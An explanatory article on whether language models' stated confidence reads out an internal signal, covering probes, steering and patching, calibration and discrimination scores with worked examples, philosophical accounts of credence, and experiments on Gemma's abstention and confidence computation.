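# Stated (verbalized) confidence in language models as a readout of internal state

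## Stated confidence, internal signals and how they are scored

A language model's stated confidence is the probability or phrase it writes when asked how sure it is of an answer. Most commercial models do not expose the probabilities they compute, so stated confidence is often the only sign of the model's doubt available to users. Researchers study whether it depends on something inside the model that varies with the chance of being right, or is just a plausible thing to write next.

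*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its experiments with a general-knowledge question from the TriviaQA dataset, which asks for the name of a hare's nest. Suppose a model correctly answers "form" and, when asked how likely that answer is to be correct, writes "90%". The number may be a readout of some quantity that formed in the model as it worked on the question and that tends to be high when its answers are right. It may instead restate how probable the word "form" was when the model produced it. It may reflect how hard the question looks, which an outsider could judge just as well from the text. Or training may have made "90%" the usual thing to write after a short answer, in which case the model would have written it after "burrow" too. All of these produce the same "90%", so the number alone can't show which explanation is right.

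The question took its current form in two papers from 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models judge whether their own answers were true. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write a confidence next to its answers to arithmetic problems. Lin and colleagues noted that a model could state well-calibrated confidence by imitating a well-calibrated person, without the stated confidence representing any state of its own.

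### From text to token probabilities

The models discussed here are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to measure uncertainty, describes how the model then processes these tokens in three phases. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers updates these vectors, one layer after another. An unembedding then turns the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

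Each layer makes its update by addition. If $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}^{(\ell)} + \text{feed-forward}^{(\ell)}$$

The attention term brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, and the feed-forward term transforms what is already at the position. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vector is a running total that later layers can use. Interpretability researchers call it the residual stream. Most of the evidence on internal confidence comes from these vectors, or activations. Gemma 3 27B, the Google model that Kumaran and colleagues mainly studied, has 62 layers, and each layer produces a vector at every position in the text.

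Information flows only forward through the text, so the activations at the word "form" are the same whether or not the model is later asked for its confidence. This is important for working out when a model computes its confidence.

At the last position the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score $z_v$ for each token $v$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

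$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A decoding procedure picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

The model generates the "90%" through this same loop. A transformer has no separate component for measuring its certainty or reporting on itself. An internal confidence signal is a quantity in the activations that varies with how likely the answer is to be right, or with how sure the model will say it is. If the stated number depends on such a signal, the signal has to reach the position where the number is about to appear and change the scores of the digits there. Researchers can test for this mechanism.

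### Probes, steering and patching

A raw activation is thousands of unlabelled numbers. The cheapest way to find out whether it contains something of interest is a probe, a small classifier or regression that takes activations as its input and leaves the model itself untouched. To build one for correctness, a researcher puts many questions to the model, saves the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and position each time, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits weights $w$ and $b$ so that

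$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The test is on questions that played no part in the fitting. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes for two models on 11,835 responses to 3,945 forecasting questions and tested them on 2,960 more. They also pooled activations across all the positions in a response, since a single position keeps only a compressed and filtered version of what came before it.

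A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness in a form that a simple function can extract. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, because the researcher supplied the labels and fitted the weights, and later layers may not compute anything similar. The probe may also have found something other than confidence. If a model is good at geography and bad at chemistry, a probe can score well by distinguishing geography questions from chemistry questions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the methods, states that probes detect encoded information but carry "no causal guarantees".

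Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma's activations at the position just after the line break that follows the answer in their prompt. The probes could recover both whether the answer was correct and the confidence Gemma would go on to state. Pushing the activations at that position towards high or low confidence did not change the stated confidence, so as far as this test could show, the stated confidence did not depend on the information the probes found there.

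Establishing use takes an intervention: change the activation, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes. Steering does this by adding a vector. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, built a vector for stated confidence from questions on which the same model had sometimes expressed high confidence and sometimes low. For each question they took the contrast between the activations in the two cases, and then they averaged the contrasts over all the questions. Because every contrast lies within one question, its difficulty and topic largely cancel out, which deals with the geography-and-chemistry problem. During a later run they replaced an activation $h$ with

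$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the averaged vector, rescaled to the typical size of an activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign of the push. If the stated number rises with positive $\alpha$ and falls with negative $\alpha$, the direction has a causal influence on the report.

How much a steering result proves depends on how hard and where the model is steered. A hard enough push may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. A vector made from differences in stated confidence may also act on the choice of digits, far downstream of any assessment of the answer. Steering that works close to the point where the number appears is therefore weaker evidence than steering that works at the answer.

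Patching avoids the artificial push by using activations from real runs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such techniques, explains patching with an experiment by Meng and colleagues on how a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The experimenters run the model normally and save its activations. They run it again with noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls sharply. Then they repeat the noisy run many times, each time copying back one saved activation at one layer and position, and record how much of the probability returns. If much of it returns, that activation carried enough information to bring back the answer.

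To apply patching to stated confidence, an experimenter copies an activation from a question on which the model reports low confidence into a run on a question where it reports high confidence. The text of the question and answer doesn't change, so if the stated number drops, something in the copied activation lowered it. As a control, the experimenter also copies activations between two questions with equally high confidence, since copying any activation disturbs the run a little. A related technique, ablation, overwrites an activation with an average over many runs. It tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour, while patching tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

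Neither technique reveals the whole mechanism. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites warnings from the methodological literature that patching results can shift considerably with the choice of prompts and outcome measure, and that a positive result is evidence of a causal contribution only under one particular set-up. Negative results can also mislead, because if several positions carry the same information, knocking out one may change nothing even though the model uses it.

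### Ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. Kumaran and colleagues showed the model its earlier answer and asked how confident it was. In one version it replied with a whole number from 0 to 100, and in another with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a range of ten percentage points. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked for the best guess and its probability in one reply. Asking works on any model that writes text, as long as the model will follow the instruction. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested a small model that handles images and text, with its weights compressed to four bits each, and got a usable number in only 64% of cases.

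A researcher with access to the model's output distribution can skip the question and take the probability of the answer itself. Long answers have low probabilities simply because they multiply many factors below one, so the usual correction is the geometric mean over the $n$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of the answer:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid \text{text before } a_t)\right)^{1/n}$$

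A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36, their product, and a token score of 0.71. Lin and colleagues point out that such numbers measure the probability of a particular wording, not confidence in the claim. A model might be certain that a hare's nest is called a form and still split its probability between "form" and "a form", leaving each with less than half.

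The same answer can also get a different token score depending on the text before it. Kim and Kang took answers from five models on four sets of questions and measured their token scores in different contexts. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed only the question, and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. An answer's token probability is therefore defined only for a given context, and any comparison with stated confidence depends on which context is chosen.

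Confidence can also be measured by asking the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the decoding, and counting how often the replies agree. If 16 of 20 replies are "form", the agreement is 0.8. Sarfati and colleagues define the measure as the share of replies in the most common group of answers, which requires some way of deciding that "10 cents" and "$0.10" belong in one group. Sampling avoids the problem of wordings but needs many runs per question. It fails when a model is consistently wrong, because high agreement then suggests certainty in a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues describe a mathematics question on which a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer while its activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

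Kadavath and colleagues' method combines asking the model with measuring its probabilities. The prompt repeats the question, presents "form" as a proposed answer, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The researcher records the probability the model assigns to (A), called P(True), regardless of which option the model would write. Unlike the token score, P(True) concerns the claim rather than its phrasing, because the two options are the same for every proposed answer. The method still requires access to the model's probabilities, and its results depend on the prompt. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) for a model's own answers tended to be near 50%.

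The remaining method uses a probe's output $\hat{p}$ as the confidence. It requires access to the model's activations and a set of answers labeled as correct or incorrect. The output partly reflects the researcher's fitting, which can correct for consistent overconfidence that remains in the model's stated confidence. A probe that outperforms stated confidence has therefore benefited from a fitting step that the stated confidence did not have.

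### Calibration, discrimination and the scores

Every method gives each answer $i$ a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. We want two separate things from $p_i$.

One is calibration, agreement between confidence and success rate. Of the answers given 70%, about 70% should be right, and likewise at every other level:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

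The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of right answers there, and average the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero means perfect calibration. The choice of bins is a matter of convention. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

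The other is discrimination, how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simpler meaning than its name. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets one would win, with ties counting half:

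$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of correct from incorrect answers. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged but can make calibration much worse.

The Brier score mixes the two. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome,

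$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

and lower is better. Writing 50% every time earns 0.25.

Two hypothetical models give the same ten answers, seven of them right, but state different confidences. Model A states 70% every time. Model B states 95% on the seven right answers and 85% on the three wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 7 right answers | 70% | 95% |
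| Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | 70% | 85% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | about 0.219 |

Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is zero. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is $(7 \times 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.7^2)/10 = 0.21$. Model A is calibrated, but its stated confidence is uninformative about which three answers are wrong.

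Model B's answers fall into two bins. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 for the right answers and 0.85 for the wrong ones, so ECE is $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.29$. In all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence. The Brier score is $(7 \times 0.05^2 + 3 \times 0.85^2)/10 = 0.2185$. Model B is overconfident, but its stated confidence is informative, because a user who noticed the pattern could use it to separate all the right answers from the wrong ones.

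The two models have almost the same Brier score, but for different reasons. The score can be split into the unavoidable spread of the outcomes, here $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones. For Model A, the penalty and the credit are both zero. For Model B, the credit is the full 0.21, but the penalty is 0.2185. Replacing Model B's 95% with 100% and its 85% with 0% would reduce its Brier score to zero, whereas changing Model A's single confidence value cannot improve its score.

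ECE can also depend on the choice of bins. In the example, putting all of Model B's answers in one wide bin lowers its ECE from 0.29 to 0.22, because the slight underconfidence on the right answers cancels part of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. With realistic amounts of data, the effect can be small. Each of Kim and Kang's comparisons of stated and token confidence used 734 to 1,155 answers, and changing how they estimated calibration error changed the difference between the two measures' errors by only 0.005 to 0.027.

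Real models can behave much like Model A. Ferdous gave a small model 100 photographs of food in clean and degraded versions and had it choose among four labels. At full precision the model was right about 90% of the time, and its stated confidence stayed close to 90%. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011, which looks excellent on its own, but an AUROC of only 0.56. On the same predictions, the average probability of the answer's tokens had a worse ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95. The sample is a narrow base for general conclusions, but it is a clear example of ECE favouring the less useful signal. Most results are less extreme. Gemma, choosing among Kumaran and colleagues' ten phrases on 7,858 trivia questions, was somewhat miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.12. Its AUROC was 0.71, which means that choosing the more confident of a right and a wrong answer would pick the right one about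 seven times in ten.

All of these scores compare stated confidence with whether the answer was correct, without using the model's activations. They therefore don't measure tracking, which means that stated confidence changes because an internal confidence signal changes. A model could reach a high AUROC without tracking, by picking up on cues of difficulty in the wording of the question. Its stated confidence could also follow an internal signal exactly and still be badly calibrated, if the signal poorly predicts which answers are correct. Evidence of tracking requires changing the internal signal and measuring whether stated confidence changes as a result.

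## What counts as the model's own belief

A researcher has to choose an internal signal before testing whether stated confidence tracks it. The literature describes four main candidates. The answer's token probability and its sampling frequency (the share of repeated runs that give that answer) describe the output. The other two are directions in the activations (weighted sums of the numbers in an activation vector), one fitted to predict whether the answer is correct and the other to predict the confidence the model will state. If all four agree, it hardly matters which one we call the model's belief.

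### A case where the candidates disagree

Suppose a model gets the hare question wrong. Over 20 runs it answers "burrow" every time, and when asked for its confidence it writes "85%". The values here are invented:

| Candidate | Value for "burrow" |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.96 |
| Sampling frequency | 1.00 |
| Probe fitted to correctness | 0.15 |
| Probe fitted to the stated number | 0.85 |

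If token probability or sampling frequency counts as the model's belief, the model is nearly certain of a falsehood, and its stated 85% is a fairly honest report. If the correctness probe reads the belief, the model internally represents "burrow" as probably wrong, and 85% badly overstates its confidence. The model's text is the same in either case. The probe fitted to the stated number can't settle which measure reflects the belief, because researchers fitted it to agree with the report, and it would make almost any report look honest.

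The probe's 0.15 is ambiguous. The model may have computed something that conflicts with its answer, such as a link between "hare" and "form" that was too weak to decide the output. Or the probe may have learned during fitting that this model usually fails on old country words, in which case 0.15 describes the type of question and the model computed nothing that conflicts with "burrow". The same ambiguity arises in a real model with the mathematics question that Liang and colleagues describe, where the answers were unanimous and wrong but the activations looked uncertain.

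In practice, the candidates for a model's belief often disagree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, probes and sampling in five small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with the other two (pooled rank correlation of 0.086). Probes and sampling agreed moderately in most conditions, but some of that agreement arose because the researchers had fitted the probes to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree.

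### Whether a model has degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether researchers who attribute credences to a model mean it literally, whether such credences exist, and whether current methods would detect them.

Keeling and Street conclude that researchers generally mean it literally when they attribute confidence to a model. Lin and colleagues, among others, treat it as a problem if a well-calibrated model is only imitating a well-calibrated person, which wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted useful probabilities. Keeling and Street also think researchers have a mentalist account in mind, on which a credence is a real state that helps to cause behaviour. On the alternative, behaviourist account, a credence is a quantity that an observer derives from a pattern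 of choices, as economists derive probabilities from preferences. Researchers need the mentalist account if they study a model's confidence to learn how it processes a question, or if they ask whether its stated confidence tracks an internal state.

Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have credences. Probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a sentence is true, so the activations contain information about truth. But a probe would also succeed if the model had something like desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. A credence also requires more than a state that separates true sentences from false ones, because it pairs a proposition with a degree of confidence.

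They are more sceptical still about measurement. A stated confidence comes out of a random draw, so the number in any one reply is partly luck. Sampling frequency depends on settings that the user chooses. The main one is temperature, $T$, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw:

$$P_T(v) \propto P(v)^{1/T}$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "form" and 0.3 to "burrow", then "form" appears in 70% of runs at a temperature of 1, about 84% at 0.5 and about 60% at 2. The model's weights don't change with temperature, so presumably any credence it has doesn't either. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, without truncating the distribution. But they see no mechanism that would make the frequencies at that setting match a credence.

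The objection that the stated number depends on sampling luck is the easiest to answer. A researcher with access to the output distribution can see the probability of every number the model might have stated, or make the model always state the most probable one. The lack of a mechanism is harder to address, and is a reason to examine the model's internals.

### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give another reason to examine a model's internal state. Economists elicit honest beliefs from people by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive money and may not be motivated by it. Researchers can, however, read and edit every activation in a model, which they cannot do with a human brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, or of a level of confidence,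 that the model uses when generating text. They set four requirements for such a representation, which it can meet to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy.** The values that researchers decode should be mostly right on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer. Credences should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which forecasters expect their best result from giving their real credence. The requirement doesn't extend to every question, since beliefs can be false.
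- **Coherence.** The values should obey the probability axioms and survive rewording. A model with a credence of 0.85 that the answer is "burrow" should not also have one of 0.6 that it is "form", if only one can be right. The decoding should also work for compound sentences, such as two claims joined by "and".
- **Uniformity.** One decoding method should work across subjects, for the locations of cities as well as for the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic: a representation that needed a new decoder for every topic would be of little help in finding out what a model believes about a new one.
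- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation in a way that suits a belief. If an experimenter changes the representation from true to false, the output should change accordingly.

None of these is enough alone. The evidence comes from an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which tested two published methods for reading beliefs from activations. The model was LLaMA 30B, according to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. One method, by Azaria and Mitchell, trained a probe for accuracy on sentences labeled true or false. The sentences included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which shows that the probe was not detecting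 truth. Accuracy fell even though some versions of the probe had been trained on other negated sentences.

The other method, by Burns and colleagues, used no labels and searched for a quantity that is coherent across a statement and its negation, but it was also fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that many properties other than truth are coherent in this sense, including "true according to most Westerners" and "true and easy to check". They also see weak evidence against uniformity in work by Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative wordings.

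Critics sometimes argue more generally that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but humans still came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein defend language models against a similar objection in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply implies that a model could have beliefs, but only experiments can show whether a given model does.

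In the "burrow" case, the two probes may each fail a different requirement. The correctness probe has some accuracy because researchers fitted it to the right answers, but the model may not use what the probe detects. The model may well use the direction fitted to the stated number, at least if it affects the choice of digits, but that direction may be inaccurate, since it could be no more than a tendency to write high numbers. Token probability and sampling frequency describe the output, so at best they are evidence about an internal belief.

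### Information the model may never use

Most claims that a model "knows" more than it says rest on correctness probes, so it is a serious objection that a probe may detect information the model doesn't use. The objection holds even when the model uses that information for another purpose. For example, a model has to represent that a question is about country words in order to answer it. But even if a probe can use the topic to predict errors, the model may not use it to judge whether it is likely to be wrong, as it would have to for the topic to serve as a confidence signal.

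One partial check on a probe is to compare it with a classifier that doesn't use the model. Ghosh and colleagues trained one on only the words of the question, weighted by how distinctive each word was, and compared it with a probe on the activations at the earliest layer where such a probe became informative. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, the probe at that layer did no better than the word classifier. For the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on questions about obscure subjects, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70 and the word classifier 0.79. Probes at later layers beat the word classifier, reaching 0.86 in the same test, though picking the best of 21 layers inflates that figure. These probes predicted disagreement among samples, not correctness, but a correctness probe needs the same comparison.

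There is some reason to expect that a dedicated confidence signal, if a model has one, affects its output. Training changes a model's weights only through their effect on its output, so it is unlikely to build such a signal if the signal has no effect. This argument doesn't apply to by-products like topic, which the model computes for other purposes.

### Tracking and calibration come apart

Even if an internal signal meets the requirements, we still need to know whether the stated number depends on that signal and whether that number matches the model's success rate. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions, with an internal confidence of 0.9 on 50 of them and 0.5 on the rest. The table gives four ways it might report its confidence.

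| | States at 0.9 / 0.5 | Right at 0.9 / 0.5 | ECE | AUROC | Steering from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks, calibrated | 90% / 50% | 45 / 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.74 | number rises to 90% |
| Tracks, miscalibrated | 90% / 50% | 30 / 10 of 50 | 0.30 | 0.71 | number rises to 90% |
| Calibrated, no tracking | 70% / 70% | 45 / 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.50 | no change |
| Neither | 95% / 95% | 45 / 25 of 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | no change |

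The model that tracks but is miscalibrated accurately reports a wrong belief, because its internal confidence is 30 points too high at both levels. Training it to write 60% and 20% would bring its calibration error to zero, but the numbers would no longer match its internal confidence. The model that always writes 70% is a larger-scale version of Model A from the earlier example, and it would write the same number whatever its internal state. Its calibration error is the same as the first model's and much lower than the miscalibrated model's.

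Ferdous's small model came close to this constant reporter, and a larger set of results shows a similar pattern. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals, the models were right 28% of the time. Recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for sampling agreement, mostly because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never went above 50%. Sampling agreement had the better Brier score, 0.147 compared with 0.171 for stated confidence. Always stating 28% would have given a Brier score of 0.202, so stated confidence carried some information. Nobody steered these models, so we can't tell from the scores how much stated confidence depended on an internal signal.

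### The abstention study

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) most directly addresses whether models use their confidence. The researchers asked whether a model's confidence governs more than the number it states, specifically whether it answers a question or abstains. Kumaran also led a separate study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

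The researchers took questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and made them multiple choice with four options. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 questions. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B but dropped it from the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

In Phase 1 the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, and used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale that probability and improve its calibration. In a separate run they showed each model its answer and had it pick one of ten confidence phrases. The models could not abstain in either run.

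Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% in Phase 1. Its token confidence from Phase 1 predicted when it would abstain, with a standardised effect about ten times that of question difficulty, the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia, or any single component of the question's meaning. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, compared with 38% for Gemma. But confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit where 0 means no predictive value) of only 0.11 for GPT-4o, so other factors accounted for much of the variation in abstention.

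Phase 3 was a steering experiment on Gemma. The researchers took 25 correct answers with a high confidence margin and 25 with a low one, where the margin is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They subtracted the low group's average activations from the high group's and added the resulting vector, or its reverse, while Gemma worked on 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the rate rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest towards high confidence.

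A mediation analysis then tried to separate two routes from steering to abstention. One was a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers. If $C_1$ to $C_4$ are the probabilities of the answers and $C_5$ that of abstaining, the measure of this shift is

$$M = \Delta \max(C_1, \dots, C_4) - \Delta C_5$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from the unsteered run. The other route was a change of policy, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same level of confidence. The analysis estimates how much steering changes each measure and how strongly each measure predicts abstention, and multiplies the two. The shift in confidence accounted for 67.1% of the total effect and the change in policy for 26.2%. Controlling for question difficulty raised the first figure to 71.0%.

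This division is less informative than it looks. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when $C_5$ was larger than the other four. $M$ is the change in the gap that determines whether Gemma abstains, so finding that $M$ accounts for most of the effect is close to finding that Gemma abstained more when abstaining became more probable. The steering vector has a similar weakness, because the margin used to build it includes the probability of abstaining. Steering showed that a direction in the middle layers controls abstention, but it is less clear whether that direction represents confidence in the answer or a tendency to choose the fifth option. A vector built from Phase 1 activations would be a cleaner test.

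In Phase 4, the prompt told each model to judge its confidence silently and to answer only if it exceeded a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence affected how often it abstained about as much as the threshold did. But at a confidence of 80%, it abstained half the time when the threshold was about 46%, although the rule called for it to answer. Gemma barely responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold. Gemma's results in this phase therefore show what it can do under a favourable prompt.

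Stated confidence also predicted abstention in Phases 2 and 4, in all four models, after the researchers controlled for token confidence and question difficulty. Yet it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.90 for token confidence alongside the calibration step, so the size of token confidence's advantage is uncertain. The two measures correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43. If the stated number were unrelated to the model's internal state, or just a noisy copy of the token probability, it should not have helped predict a decision in a different run. This is evidence that stated confidence and the decision to abstain share a source inside the model, although it is a correlation and none of the four phases steered the stated number.

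### Two readouts and a weak signal of correctness

To look for the common source, Kumaran and colleagues fitted linear probes to Gemma's activations at the last token before its Phase 1 answer. At layer 37, the activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token confidence. These predictions were largely independent. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in stated confidence than token confidence alone, and 45 points more of the variance in token confidence than stated confidence alone. Adding either measure to the activations improved the prediction of the other by less than 0.3 points. Activations from the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost none of the variance.

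The researchers call both the answer probabilities and the stated phrase "lossy readouts" of a richer representation because of this pattern. The activations contain nearly all the information in either measure that helps predict the other, but each measure alone misses much of what the activations contain. On this view, the model forms an internal confidence with several components, and each measure reflects part of it.

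The word "representation" may suggest more unity than the data support, because an activation has thousands of components and could contain two unrelated signals that produce the same figures. The activations predict token confidence, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer probabilities from the final activation at that position. The result for stated confidence is more interesting because the model stated its confidence in a separate run with a different prompt. Because the runs were separate, the probed activations can't have directly caused the stated phrase. Showing how stated confidence arises requires interventions in the run that produces it, as in the experiments on whether a model retrieves a cached confidence.

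The same activations predicted Gemma's confidence well but its correctness poorly. The best correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of Gemma's token confidence. A stated confidence could therefore track the confidence signal in these activations perfectly and still be of little help to a user. The part of the correctness probe's output that the two confidence measures didn't explain predicted abstention no better than chance, at 0.51. So this experiment showed no sign of the situation described in the "burrow" case, in which the model has a strong internal indication of error that its confidence leaves out. The finding covers one model, a linear probe, a position before the answer, and questions that OpenAI designed to be hard. Probes after the answer may do better.

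One result suggests that confidence alone doesn't decide whether the model abstains. Gemma's Phase 1 activations predicted its later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77 even after Kumaran and colleagues removed what stated and token confidence could explain. Controlling for the probabilities of all four options, question difficulty and the meaning of the question barely lowered the figure. The researchers don't know what information in the activations makes this prediction possible.

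## How a stated confidence is computed inside the model

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Kumaran and colleagues intervened in the run that produces the stated confidence, which the abstention study did not do.

There are two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model works out a confidence from the question and answer only when the prompt asks for one. The alternative, cached retrieval, is that the model evaluates an answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves it if the prompt asks for a confidence. Cached retrieval has a precedent in factual recall, where Geva and colleagues found that models gather facts about a subject at the last token of its name and retrieve the relevant one later.

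Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether the stated confidence just restates the answer's token probability or comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

### The set-up

Gemma first answered each trivia question in a few words. In a new run, it received the question and its own answer, followed by a line break, more than a hundred tokens of instructions listing the ten confidence phrases, and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. The prompt did not allow any reasoning. Each phrase began with a different token, so the model's next token was enough to identify which phrase it would choose.

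Most of the experiments compare two positions in this prompt: the newline token after the answer, and the final colon, or reporting position, where the model produces its stated confidence. The newline's activations can't depend on the request for a confidence, because that request comes later and information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Strictly, the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues show what Gemma computes when it rereads its own answer, before it is asked for a confidence. They argue that the newline activation is the same as it would be if Gemma had just generated the answer, but that is true only if the preceding text is the same. Here the text differed, because the confidence prompt opens by introducing a question and an answer that Gemma gave earlier, while the original answers came from a prompt that opened with the confidence instructions.

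### Interventions at the newline

The researchers began with steering. At each layer and position, they averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector reflects a difference in stated confidence, not in correctness. They then added the vector to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, on 200 other questions where Gemma's average stated confidence was 0.55.

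Steering at the newline moved the stated confidence in the intended direction, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the reporting position, it worked best at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the newline, which served as a control. If Gemma computed its confidence only at the reporting position, steering at the newline should have had no effect. The order of the layers also fits a signal that forms at the newline and then moves to the reporting position.

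Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions kept activations within the range that ordinary text produces, but their figures support this only for the weaker of the two main settings. At the stronger setting, the cosine similarity between steered and unsteered newline activations was 0.992 to 0.994, while 90% of natural pairs fell between 0.998 and 1.000. The same steering applied to the next token moved its activations about as far without changing the stated confidence, so general disruption is still an unlikely explanation for the effect at the newline.

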